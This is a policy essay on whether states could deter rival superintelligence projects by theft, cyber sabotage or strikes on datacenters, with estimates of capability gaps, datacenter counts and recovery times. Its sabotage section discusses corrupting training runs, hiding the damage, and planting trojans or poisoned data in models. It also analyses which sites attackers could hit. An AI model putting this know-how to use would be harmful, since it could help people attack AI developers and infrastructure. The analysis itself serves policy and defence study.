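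Spying can also reduce the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja grant that poor visibility could drive states to escalate too early or by mistake, and a government that can read its rival's test results has less reason to assume the worst. But spies can report only on the projects they have entered, so they cannot rule out a hidden one elsewhere. A developer that discovers an intruder can also leave the intruder in place and feed them false information.

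### Why theft might remove the reason to attack

A state has most to fear from a rival's AI when its own is much worse. If China copied the leading American model on the day its developer finished it, the two countries would have the same model, and China would have less reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a decisive gap will open, partly because such theft is possible. In his later review, Delaney applies the same reasoning to a recursion, provided that the trailing state can still steal weights once the recursion is well under way.

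For this reason, the commenter who defends MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article calls weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack". This stretches the usual meaning, because theft leaves the developer's chips, model and training run intact, but it does take away much of the advantage the developer was seeking. Theft reduces the value of a project's success, whereas sabotage reduces the chance of it. A project that costs 1 and has a one-in-two chance of success is worthwhile on average only if success is worth more than 2. If having the model alone is worth 10 and sharing it with a rival is worth 1.5, a state that is sure the rival will steal the model has no reason to start, even if nobody sabotages the training run.

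Companies also earn money from their models, so the prospect of theft would hardly stop them developing new ones. But it might make a government less willing to pay for a crash programme meant only to get ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, a leader in the AI race that makes its weights impossible to steal also takes away one of its rivals' less violent options.

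However, stealing a copy does not reduce the fear that the developer will lose control of its AI. If the Chinese government thought an American model was likely to escape human control, running a second copy in China would only add to the danger, and the government would still want to stop the American project.

### How far Chinese models are behind

Recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from about two months to about nine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

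Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming the visible parts of websites and apps. It did much worse at hacking, which matters more to a rival's military. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing bodies, tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in web browser software into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

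The gap seemed to narrow further in the autumn. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind in performance, down from 15% earlier in the year. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. In late October, the South Korean article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But a month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

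These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a 3% difference in test scores does not correspond to any particular number of months. They are also all limited to released models. The unreleased models are the ones that would alarm a rival, and only someone with inside access can compare those.

China's position in AI may depend partly on American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of the apparent Chinese progress comes from capabilities extracted from those models. Brookings researchers have suggested, according to Just Security, that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come so close to American ones with far less computing power. If so, the gap is small partly because American companies have not managed to stop the copying. Stopping it would widen the gap and give China more reason for sabotage.

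### What a thief still lacks

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, found that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. If both countries devoted all of it to running the same model, the United States could run more than five copies for every Chinese one. In a recursion the copies do the research, so the United States would pull ahead again even if both sides started with the same model. Delaney raises this objection to his own argument that theft could prevent a large lead.

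The shortage of computing power is already affecting Chinese companies. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because of it, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. In January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu cited American chip controls as a constraint, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026), though one analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia's chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, calls China's deficit large and growing, and describes how Chinese developers try to get round it by smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware over the internet. A thief could probably run a stolen model on smuggled chips, but running it on rented foreign machines would risk exposing the theft.

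Chinese-made chips would be less useful for running a stolen American model than their number suggests. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting models to them. Developers would have to do the same work on a stolen American model, without help from the people who built it.

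A stolen model also goes out of date. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a stolen model that nobody improved would be eight points behind after seven months, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. During a recursion, it would fall behind much faster. To keep up, a thief would have to steal repeatedly or learn to improve the model.

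A state that steals only a model's weights gets the result of training but not the data, the code, the failed experiments or the researchers' judgement. A state with a strong AI industry, such as China, could work out much of the rest for itself, and might even use the stolen model to help. Russia, which Delaney thinks has more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete, would get much less from a theft. So the states with the most reason to sabotage would gain the least from stealing instead.

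### Corrupting a training run

A saboteur inside a developer's network could tamper with a training run's data, code or settings, or make the hardware produce small errors. The model would then learn more slowly, learn the wrong things, or acquire a hidden fault.

Developers monitor training runs because they often go wrong even without sabotage. They track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data, which should fall along a fairly smooth curve. They also test saved copies of the model on standard tasks and compare the results with forecasts from smaller runs. Chips and cables often fail. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and still kept the run working for more than 90% of the time. A saboteur who only crashed the run would cause the kind of interruption that developers already handle several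 times a day.

Subtle sabotage goes unnoticed for longer but does less damage per day. If an attacker made training 10% less efficient and nobody ever noticed, a run that should take 100 days would take about 111. A more harmful change would show up sooner in the training loss or test results.

After finding the damage, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint from before the attack, closes the way in, and repeats the lost training. Suppose a 100-day run is going well until day 40, when an attacker corrupts it, and the developer notices on day 60. The developer loses the 20 days in between, plus the time for the clean-up. In general, if the corruption starts on day *c*, the developer detects it on day *d*, and the clean-up takes *r* days,

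$$\text{delay} = (d - c) + r$$

With a clean-up of ten days, the results depend on the day of detection as follows.

| Developer detects the damage on | Total delay | Sound model ready on |
|---|---|---|
| Day 41 | 11 days | Day 111 |
| Day 60 | 30 days | Day 130 |
| Day 100, as training ends | 70 days | Day 170 |
| Day 150, with the model in use | 120 days | Day 220 |
| Day 210, with the model in use | 180 days | Day 280 |

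Delaney counts sabotage as serious if it delays American AI by at least six months. In this example, a single attack would cause that much delay only if the corruption went unnoticed until 110 days after training ended, while the company's staff and customers were using the model. Even an attack on the first day of the run would have to stay hidden for 70 days after it ended. An attacker therefore needs concealment more than destructive power, and damage large enough to matter is hard to hide.

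Recovery would take longer if the attacker had also spoiled the old checkpoints, or if the developer could not tell when the tampering began. In the first case, the developer who noticed on day 60 would have to start again and would lose 60 days plus the time needed for clean-up. In the second, if the tampering might have started as early as day 20, a cautious developer would go back to day 20 and lose 40 days, half of them unnecessarily. Good records and checkpoints that nobody can alter would prevent both problems, and they cost far less than keeping every intruder out.

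The calculation also counts only the training run, which is seldom the whole project. While one run is down, researchers can work on other experiments and use earlier models. But a company that finds a foreign intruder in one run may feel obliged to stop and inspect all its runs.

### What Stuxnet and the exercises suggest

Stuxnet is the best-known case of a state using software to hold back another state's strategic programme. The worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds and was designed to hide the problem from the operators. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, which matches Abecassis's figure of 11%. American officials said the attack delayed the programme by 18 months to two years, while some outside analysts found hardly any delay, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

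A Stuxnet against AI would probably cause a shorter delay than the original did, because Iran had to build new centrifuges, whereas a developer with a corrupted model needs only a clean checkpoint and time on chips it already has. But AI moves faster than uranium enrichment did. A delay of 18 months would be more than twice the average gap between American and Chinese models, so even a much less successful attack could change who was ahead.

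Nobody has publicly documented a state's attempt to stop a frontier training run, so the other evidence comes from games. Abecassis draws on tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a race to superintelligence, and on one he calls Superintelligence Rising, probably the game Intelligence Rising. He calls the mutual sabotage he saw in these games a stable dynamic. In a sense it is, but the race continues, whereas MAIM is supposed to produce restraint.

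In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments which saw themselves falling behind sometimes resorted to military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. They would have had little reason to go that far if they had found covert sabotage sufficient. But a facilitator decides what each improvised action achieves, and the three people who ran the 43 games up to July 2024 had also helped create the game. The games are therefore better evidence of what people in such a position might try than of whether it would work.

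Game theory also gives some support to the idea that states would keep sabotaging each other. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both cooperated. In the paper's basic model, cooperation between the United States and China yields the highest economic growth, but the outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Such a model cannot show how much damage the sabotage does, because whoever builds it has to choose the payoffs.

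The evidence on cyberattacks mostly supports Abecassis's view that sabotage only delays a project. Developers routinely recover from checkpoints, and Stuxnet left most of its targets undamaged. Whether a delay can deter a determined state depends on how much the delay matters.

### When a delay is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off the most dangerous projects only for some years, until states can agree on a verifiable regime. A series of delays could serve that purpose if each one gave the attacker time to catch up or both governments time to negotiate.

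How much a delay helps the attacker depends on how far behind it is. If China is seven months behind, the 30-day delay in the example above closes about a seventh of the gap. If it is two months behind, the same delay closes half. Sabotage is therefore most useful to a state that is already close, though such a state has less reason to fear domination. If two projects delay each other by 30 days, the gap between them stays the same, which is roughly what Abecassis saw in the exercises.

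A short delay would matter most near the start of a recursion. If the leader planned to begin in March and its rival would be ready in April, a 30-day setback in February would erase the leader's advantage. But the attacker would have to know both dates, and an attack a few months earlier might not reduce the leader's advantage at all.

Sabotage can also make the victim afraid to use its own model, even after it has made up the lost time. Delaney imagines China planting malicious code, or merely claiming to have done so. That code could include trojans, which are hidden faults that make a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger. If the United States then kept the model out of military work, it would struggle to turn its lead into a decisive advantage. This is the strongest reply to Abecassis, because restoring a checkpoint helps only if the developer knows which checkpoints are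 safe. If China only claimed to have planted code, without saying when, the developer would have to inspect the model's whole history, and it has no reliable way to find poisoned training data.

Weak security makes such a claim believable. A company that knows foreign spies have been in its network, or cannot show that they have not, cannot convincingly deny it. But a state that often made the claim without proof would soon lose credibility. Distrust would also restrict some uses more than others. A general might refuse to rely on a suspect model, while the company kept using it for research whose results people could check.

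Those checks would become rarer in a recursion. A hidden fault could then pass from one generation of AI to the next, and the developer would have to discard several generations to be sure of removing it. The sabotage would be more damaging to the victim, but it could also make the AI more dangerous to everyone, since a model is harder to control when it has faults its developer does not understand. A state that attacks because it fears a loss of control has good reason to avoid this method.

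### Whether attackers run out of openings

A single attack is unlikely to delay a training run by many months, so the attacker would have to attack repeatedly. Suppose the developer gets ten good days of training between attacks, and each attack sets it back 30 days, as in the example. A 100-day run would then take 370 days, but the attacker would need nine successful intrusions. The developer would probably get faster at detecting and repairing the damage. If each attack after the first took only five days to notice and five to clean up, the nine attacks would stretch the run to 210 days.

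Each attack may also close the route it used. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in Microsoft's Windows, and Microsoft fixed them for all users after researchers discovered the worm in 2010. Spies can use one flaw for years if they leave everything working, but sabotage causes harm that starts an investigation, which may find the spies as well.

Some openings last longer than others. A company can repair a software flaw within hours or days of learning about it, and can dismiss an insider it has caught, but it takes much longer to change how thousands of employees work or to replace equipment from a supplier it no longer trusts. Engineers at an AI company also change its software constantly, which introduces new flaws, and AI systems are making flaws quicker to find. With security as weak as it is now, a capable state could probably replace some of the openings it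 lost. It is much more doubtful that it could do so nine times in a year against a developer that knew it was under attack and perhaps had its government's help.

The need to keep openings secret also makes the threat hard to communicate. A government can parade a missile without making it less useful, but if it explained how it would get into a rival's training cluster, the rival would close the route. It could prove its ability with a small attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such early escalation can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the attack would probably use up an opening and alert the developer. A state with only two or three good openings would have to choose between proving that it could sabotage the project and keeping the means to do it.

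## How many datacenters frontier AI depends on

A state that can no longer break into a rival's network can still threaten the datacenters where the rival trains its models. How effective that threat is depends on how many datacenters there are, and people who argue about the number often count different things. The world has hundreds of AI datacenters, but only five to about two dozen could do much of the training of a leading model. One developer may rely on two large sites and another on more than a dozen, while a single training run may fit into one site.

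To judge whether an attack would stop a particular AI project, a rival has to know how many datacenters the developer uses and how many the training run needs. The worldwide total matters mainly because it limits how much computing power the developer could borrow after an attack.

### How outsiders count and measure the sites

Most of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose database covered 99 AI datacenters at the end of November 2026. Epoch counts buildings that run AI chips as one datacenter if they are near each other (usually within 10 km) and share an operator or hardware owner, even if they don't share a network.

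Counts also vary with whether linked or nearby sites are treated as one. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks several linked campuses as one "AI supercomputer", so Google's sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs are a single entry. Epoch AI lists those sites separately. It also lists OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, separately from the site 20 km away that its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes. The more useful way to count depends on the kind of attack, since the distance between buildings matters for missiles and the network connections between them matter for hacking.

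Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts measure a site they have never entered. They find it through news reports, company announcements or earlier satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, near rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The analysts count the cooling units, measure the fans, and estimate the power that the computing hardware can draw, called IT power:

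$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip and its share of the server need. Multiplying that number by the chips' peak speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents.

Building permits and company statements provide a check on the power estimates. At Google's site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit suggested. About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates can be badly wrong when the analysts misidentify the equipment, as when they first estimated an implausible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. The method also works poorly on Amazon's standard buildings,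 which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Often nobody outside the companies knows who is using a site or how much of it they are using.

An intelligence service with its own satellites could presumably find large datacenters at least as well as Epoch AI does. Small ones are harder to find, and Epoch AI says it probably misses many below 100 MW.

The share of the world's AI computing covered by Epoch AI's database has grown quickly, mostly because Epoch added sites that already existed, not because AI computing became much more concentrated. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 15%. By mid-September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%. Globaia (2026) published a copy of the data in early September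 that traces each site's capacity back in time. The sites in that copy already held about 5.8 million H100-equivalents in November 2025, or 39% of the world total at the time. So about 24 of the 29 percentage points came from better coverage and only about five from construction. This split is rough because the copy assumes steady growth between observations, so it counts some chips before they were running.

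On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, but with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

### The largest sites

At the end of November, these were the five largest sites by computing capacity:

| Site | Location | Known users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
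| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, because it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. Small differences between sites in this table mean little, since three days earlier Epoch AI had listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter less than the table shows.

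Calculating these sites' share of world computing power requires an estimate of the world total. The sites Epoch AI tracked in early September had about 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the 15.7 GW it tracked at the end of November corresponds to 16.5 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46% of the world total, the total is about 36 million, though the range of coverage estimates makes anything from 21 to 55 million plausible.

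| Group of sites | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 4.9 million | 14% | 9–23% |
| Top ten | 7.0 million | 19% | 13–33% |
| Top twenty | 9.0 million | 25% | 16–43% |

The figures for the top ten and twenty are less certain because most of the numbers below sixth place come from the last full list of sites, which Epoch AI published in June, and some of them are forecasts of capacity due by the autumn. The same calculation for June gives 12%, 18% and 25%, so the figures have hardly changed since then.

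An attacker who destroyed the five largest datacenters would leave roughly 86% of the world's AI computing power intact. But much of the remaining computing power belongs to companies uninvolved in the targeted project, or is used to rank posts and advertisements on social media. The attack could still be a disaster for a developer whose training run was at one of the five sites.

### How many sites one training run needs

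The number of chips a training run needs depends on the amount of arithmetic and the time available. If *C* is the total number of operations, *P* the peak speed of one H100, *u* the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and *T* the length of the run, then the number of H100-equivalents is

$$N = \frac{C}{P \times u \times T}$$

Grok 4, a 2025 model by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run whose size Epoch AI lists, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 2×10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At 35% of that rate, about 84,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the run in 100 days. At least 23 sites on the June list are that large.

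The computation used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a run starting now would use about ten times as much computation as Grok 4's and would need about 840,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Colossus 2 could finish it in 57 days and Abilene in 82. The other three of the five largest sites would each take less than 110 days, and the sixth-largest, Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, would take about 131.

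The number of frontier datacenters therefore depends on how much of the training a site must be able to do. Five sites could each do all of such a run within four months, and at least 13 could each do a quarter of it in 100 days. Both counts assume that the run gets the whole site, which is often false. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that one site can run many jobs for several users. Developers have also stopped publishing the size of their runs, and the latest runs may be smaller or larger than the trend suggests.

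On these numbers, the commenter who defends MAIM is right that there are few frontier datacenters. A rival that knew which site a developer was using could interrupt a very large run by attacking that site alone, though the developer might continue on other chips.

### Why larger sites do not always mean more concentration

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. At the end of 2025, the largest site held 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.4% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then. Colossus 2 now holds about 4% of the estimated world total. Measured by share of the world total, the loss of one site matters more each year.

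However, developers are also adding sites. Anthropic's campus at New Carlisle made up 39% of its computing power at the end of 2025 and has since grown by about three-quarters. But in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI expected Anthropic's total to roughly quadruple over the year, to about 4.8 million. If it does, New Carlisle's share will fall to 17%.

Developers differ greatly in how much they depend on a single site. The table compares the largest site each developer used at the end of 2025 with the developer's total computing power, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

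| Developer | H100-equivalents used (90% range) | Largest site | Share of the developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Fairwater Atlanta | At most 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google New Albany | At most 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | New Carlisle | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta Temple | At most 17% |
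| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Colossus 1 or 2 | 45% each |

"At most" means that the developer may have shared the site with others. SpaceXAI was by far the easiest to stop, since two sites in the same city held about 90% of its computing power. Google was the hardest, since the largest of its 13 operating sites on the June list had only 18% of their combined capacity. Meta's computing power has probably become more concentrated since then, because Prometheus grew from fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 770,000.

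These dependencies can change within months. In 2026, SpaceXAI rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Anthropic also uses New Carlisle and Google's chips, and probably two sites in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* describes another probable site in New York State, which held 59,000 H100-equivalents in August and should reach 527,000 in early 2027. Losing one site would now hurt Anthropic less than it would have a year ago, but a strike could hurt it in more places. An attack on the two Colossus sites in Memphis would harm both SpaceXAI and Anthropic, so a state that wanted to stop only one of them might end up in a dispute with both.

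OpenAI is adding sites too. The June list includes seven American sites for its Stargate project, of which only Abilene was running then. The Shackelford site alone should eventually hold 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as Colossus 2 holds today.

Training runs may outgrow even sites of this size. The computing they need grows about fivefold each year, while the capacity of the largest site grows about 3.3-fold. If both trends continued and runs stayed equally long, the number of record-sized sites needed for a leading run would grow about 1.5-fold each year. The pressure to train across several sites could be greatest in the coming months. Epoch AI, in a June analysis reposted as *Largest AI Data Center*, expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It had also projected that by late 2027 the largest run could use around 2.5 million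 H100-equivalents, far more than any site operating now has. A developer could train across several sites, accept a longer run, or wait for a larger site such as QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, which is due to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or around 5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies.

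This matters for sabotage as well as for recovery. A hacker who got into the systems one of these companies uses to manage its datacenters might reach many sites at once, however far apart they are. Spreading a project over 20 buildings of the same cloud provider therefore protects it better against missiles than against intruders. Using several providers would help against both, though each has its own staff and suppliers whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

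The five leading developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation. If new chips took six months to install instead of three, only 12 million would have been running, and their share would be about half.

The rest includes smaller AI companies, scientific models, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. In an emergency, the US government could ask the five big owners to turn some of these chips over to a damaged project. These owners held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, eight times what OpenAI used. The government would need legal powers or the companies' cooperation, and other customers would lose service. But a rival planning an attack could not assume that the developer would have only its own chips to use afterward.

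That outside reserve may shrink relative to the leading projects. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and both have been growing faster than the total. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% and expand their computing power a third faster than the world total each year would have about 80% within five years. They would then have far more chips of their own to fall back on but could borrow little from others.

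### Why chips that serve users are a reserve

AI companies use chips for final training runs, research experiments, and answering users' requests (inference). In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and development and half for inference. Epoch AI found that in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that also held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's total.

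This gives a developer a lot of room to recover. Suppose it has 1.74 million H100-equivalents, as OpenAI did, and uses half of them to serve users. An attack then destroys a site where 300,000 were training its next model. The developer can replace them all by taking 34% of the chips that serve users, and resume training from its last saved copy. Customers would get slower answers or lower limits, and the company would lose revenue, but the model could still be finished nearly on time. The developer could also pause some experiments, which wouldn't affect customers but would slow research for later models.

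A company would probably hesitate to turn away a third of its business, but a government would hesitate less if it believed the country's survival was at stake. MAIM is supposed to work in that situation.

The reserve is less useful if it is in the same place as the training run. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Project Rainier, the Amazon network that includes New Carlisle, used most of its chips for inference. A strike on New Carlisle could therefore destroy part of the reserve along with any training there.

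Not all chips are interchangeable. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia chips, but Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and its engineers would have to adapt a training run before moving it from one kind to another. Some capacity is also outside the developer's control. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Microsoft may run OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips equal to up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI may be unable to reassign them to research.

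The largest obstacle is that ordinary training needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while inference works well on small groups of chips in many places. If a developer can't make distant sites work together, it can fall back only on other sites that are large enough for training on their own. For OpenAI in late 2026, these include Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta and Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, so an attacker would have to hit at least three places to force OpenAI onto smaller sites.

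During an intelligence recursion, the distinction between training and inference would matter less. AI systems that do research run on the same kind of chips as those that serve customers, and many copies can work separately on small clusters. Destroying the largest site would then stop some of the copies and perhaps the next training run, but the other copies would continue working elsewhere.

### What outsiders know about Chinese sites

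Much less information is available about China. The best-documented large site is Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it had 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, and should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Colossus 2 already has 18 times Horinger's current computing power.

Chinese sites also show that a datacenter's power draw can be a misleading guide to its computing capacity. Alibaba's datacenter at Zhangbei draws almost the same amount of power as Horinger but has only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it probably uses H20 chips, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export controls. As recently as June, Epoch AI estimated that it had 130,000. Satellite images show the cooling equipment but not the chips, so an American planner who relied on them could overestimate a Chinese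 site's capacity fourfold.

A leading American training run of the size estimated above would need about ten sites like Horinger. But Chinese developers get good results with much less computing power. A run as large as Grok 4's would take about 103 days at Horinger alone, so one site could be enough for Chinese companies as well if they train models of that size.

Concentration within each country is hard to compare. If the Federal Reserve's 2025 shares of 14% for China and 74% for the United States still hold, China has about 5 million H100-equivalents and the United States about 27 million. Horinger would then have less than 2% of the Chinese total, and Colossus 2 more than 5% of the American total. That suggests that Chinese computing power is spread over more and smaller sites, which would make it harder to destroy, but the difference could also reflect how few Chinese sites outsiders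 have found. Epoch AI publishes its older data on Chinese clusters only in anonymised and rounded form, and its *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates of what Chinese companies own.

The difference in total computing power is much clearer, and it leaves China less able to absorb losses. Destroying 1 million H100-equivalents would eliminate about a fifth of China's total, but less than 4% of the United States'. China is unlikely to catch up soon with chips of its own. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, as Huawei. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips should get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte as Huawei's. At those ratios, Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

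Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, and some of the largest new sites are outside both China and the United States. DayOne's Nusajaya datacenter in Malaysia has 473 MW of IT power, more than Horinger and Zhangbei combined. Epoch AI does not name the datacenter's users. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates should reach 2 million H100-equivalents in 2028. To bomb such a site, the United States or China would have to attack a third country.

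## What it takes to knock datacenters out, and for how long

In 2026 Iran attacked commercial datacenters in two neighbouring countries, and some were still out of service six months later. The attacks are the best evidence so far of how badly a small strike can damage a datacenter. How far a similar strike would set back an AI project depends on how quickly the owner could replace the lost equipment and how many other sites it could use in the meantime.

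### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf datacenters

After the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones, which are cheap and explode on impact, struck two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third AWS datacenter. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by two researchers at the British defence think tank, calls these strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, meaning datacenters that rent computing power to all kinds of customers.

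AWS first described a local power problem and confirmed the drone strikes a day later, according to DroneXL (2026). The strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted the electricity supply, and in some places the water used to put out the fires did further damage. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* lists three large UAE banks, two payment platforms, and Careem, a taxi and food delivery app, among the customers that had outages.

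AWS divides each of its regions into physically separate availability zones so that one accident should not disable two of them. The March drone strikes hit two of the three zones in the UAE. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that a second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

Some of Iran's claims about these attacks are better confirmed than others. The March damage is certain, because Amazon reported it. In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted an Amazon site in Bahrain, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had started a fire at a company's facility but did not name the company. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran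 strike, reports say*, cites a Financial Times source who said the facility was Amazon's.

The Guard's largest and least certain claim, made on 21 July, was that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain. BTW Media noted at the time that neither Amazon, Bahrain nor the United States had confirmed this, and that AWS's status page showed no new damage. Satellite images do show damage, which a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), describes as extensive. ICTbusiness says that European images show damage in two Bahraini towns, and that the national telecoms operator runs a site for AWS in one of them. So Iran very probably hit the buildings. But Amazon had moved its operations off the site in April (Morales, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*,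 2026), so the July missiles can have interrupted very little.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

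### How much of this applies to frontier AI

The Gulf attacks show that a few cheap drones can put a datacenter out of service for more than half a year, and that a near miss can do serious damage. But the outage lasted this long partly because of the war. Amazon had little reason to rebuild quickly in a place that Iran might attack again, and most of its customers had already left. A developer that lost a training site in Tennessee would want to restore it as soon as possible.

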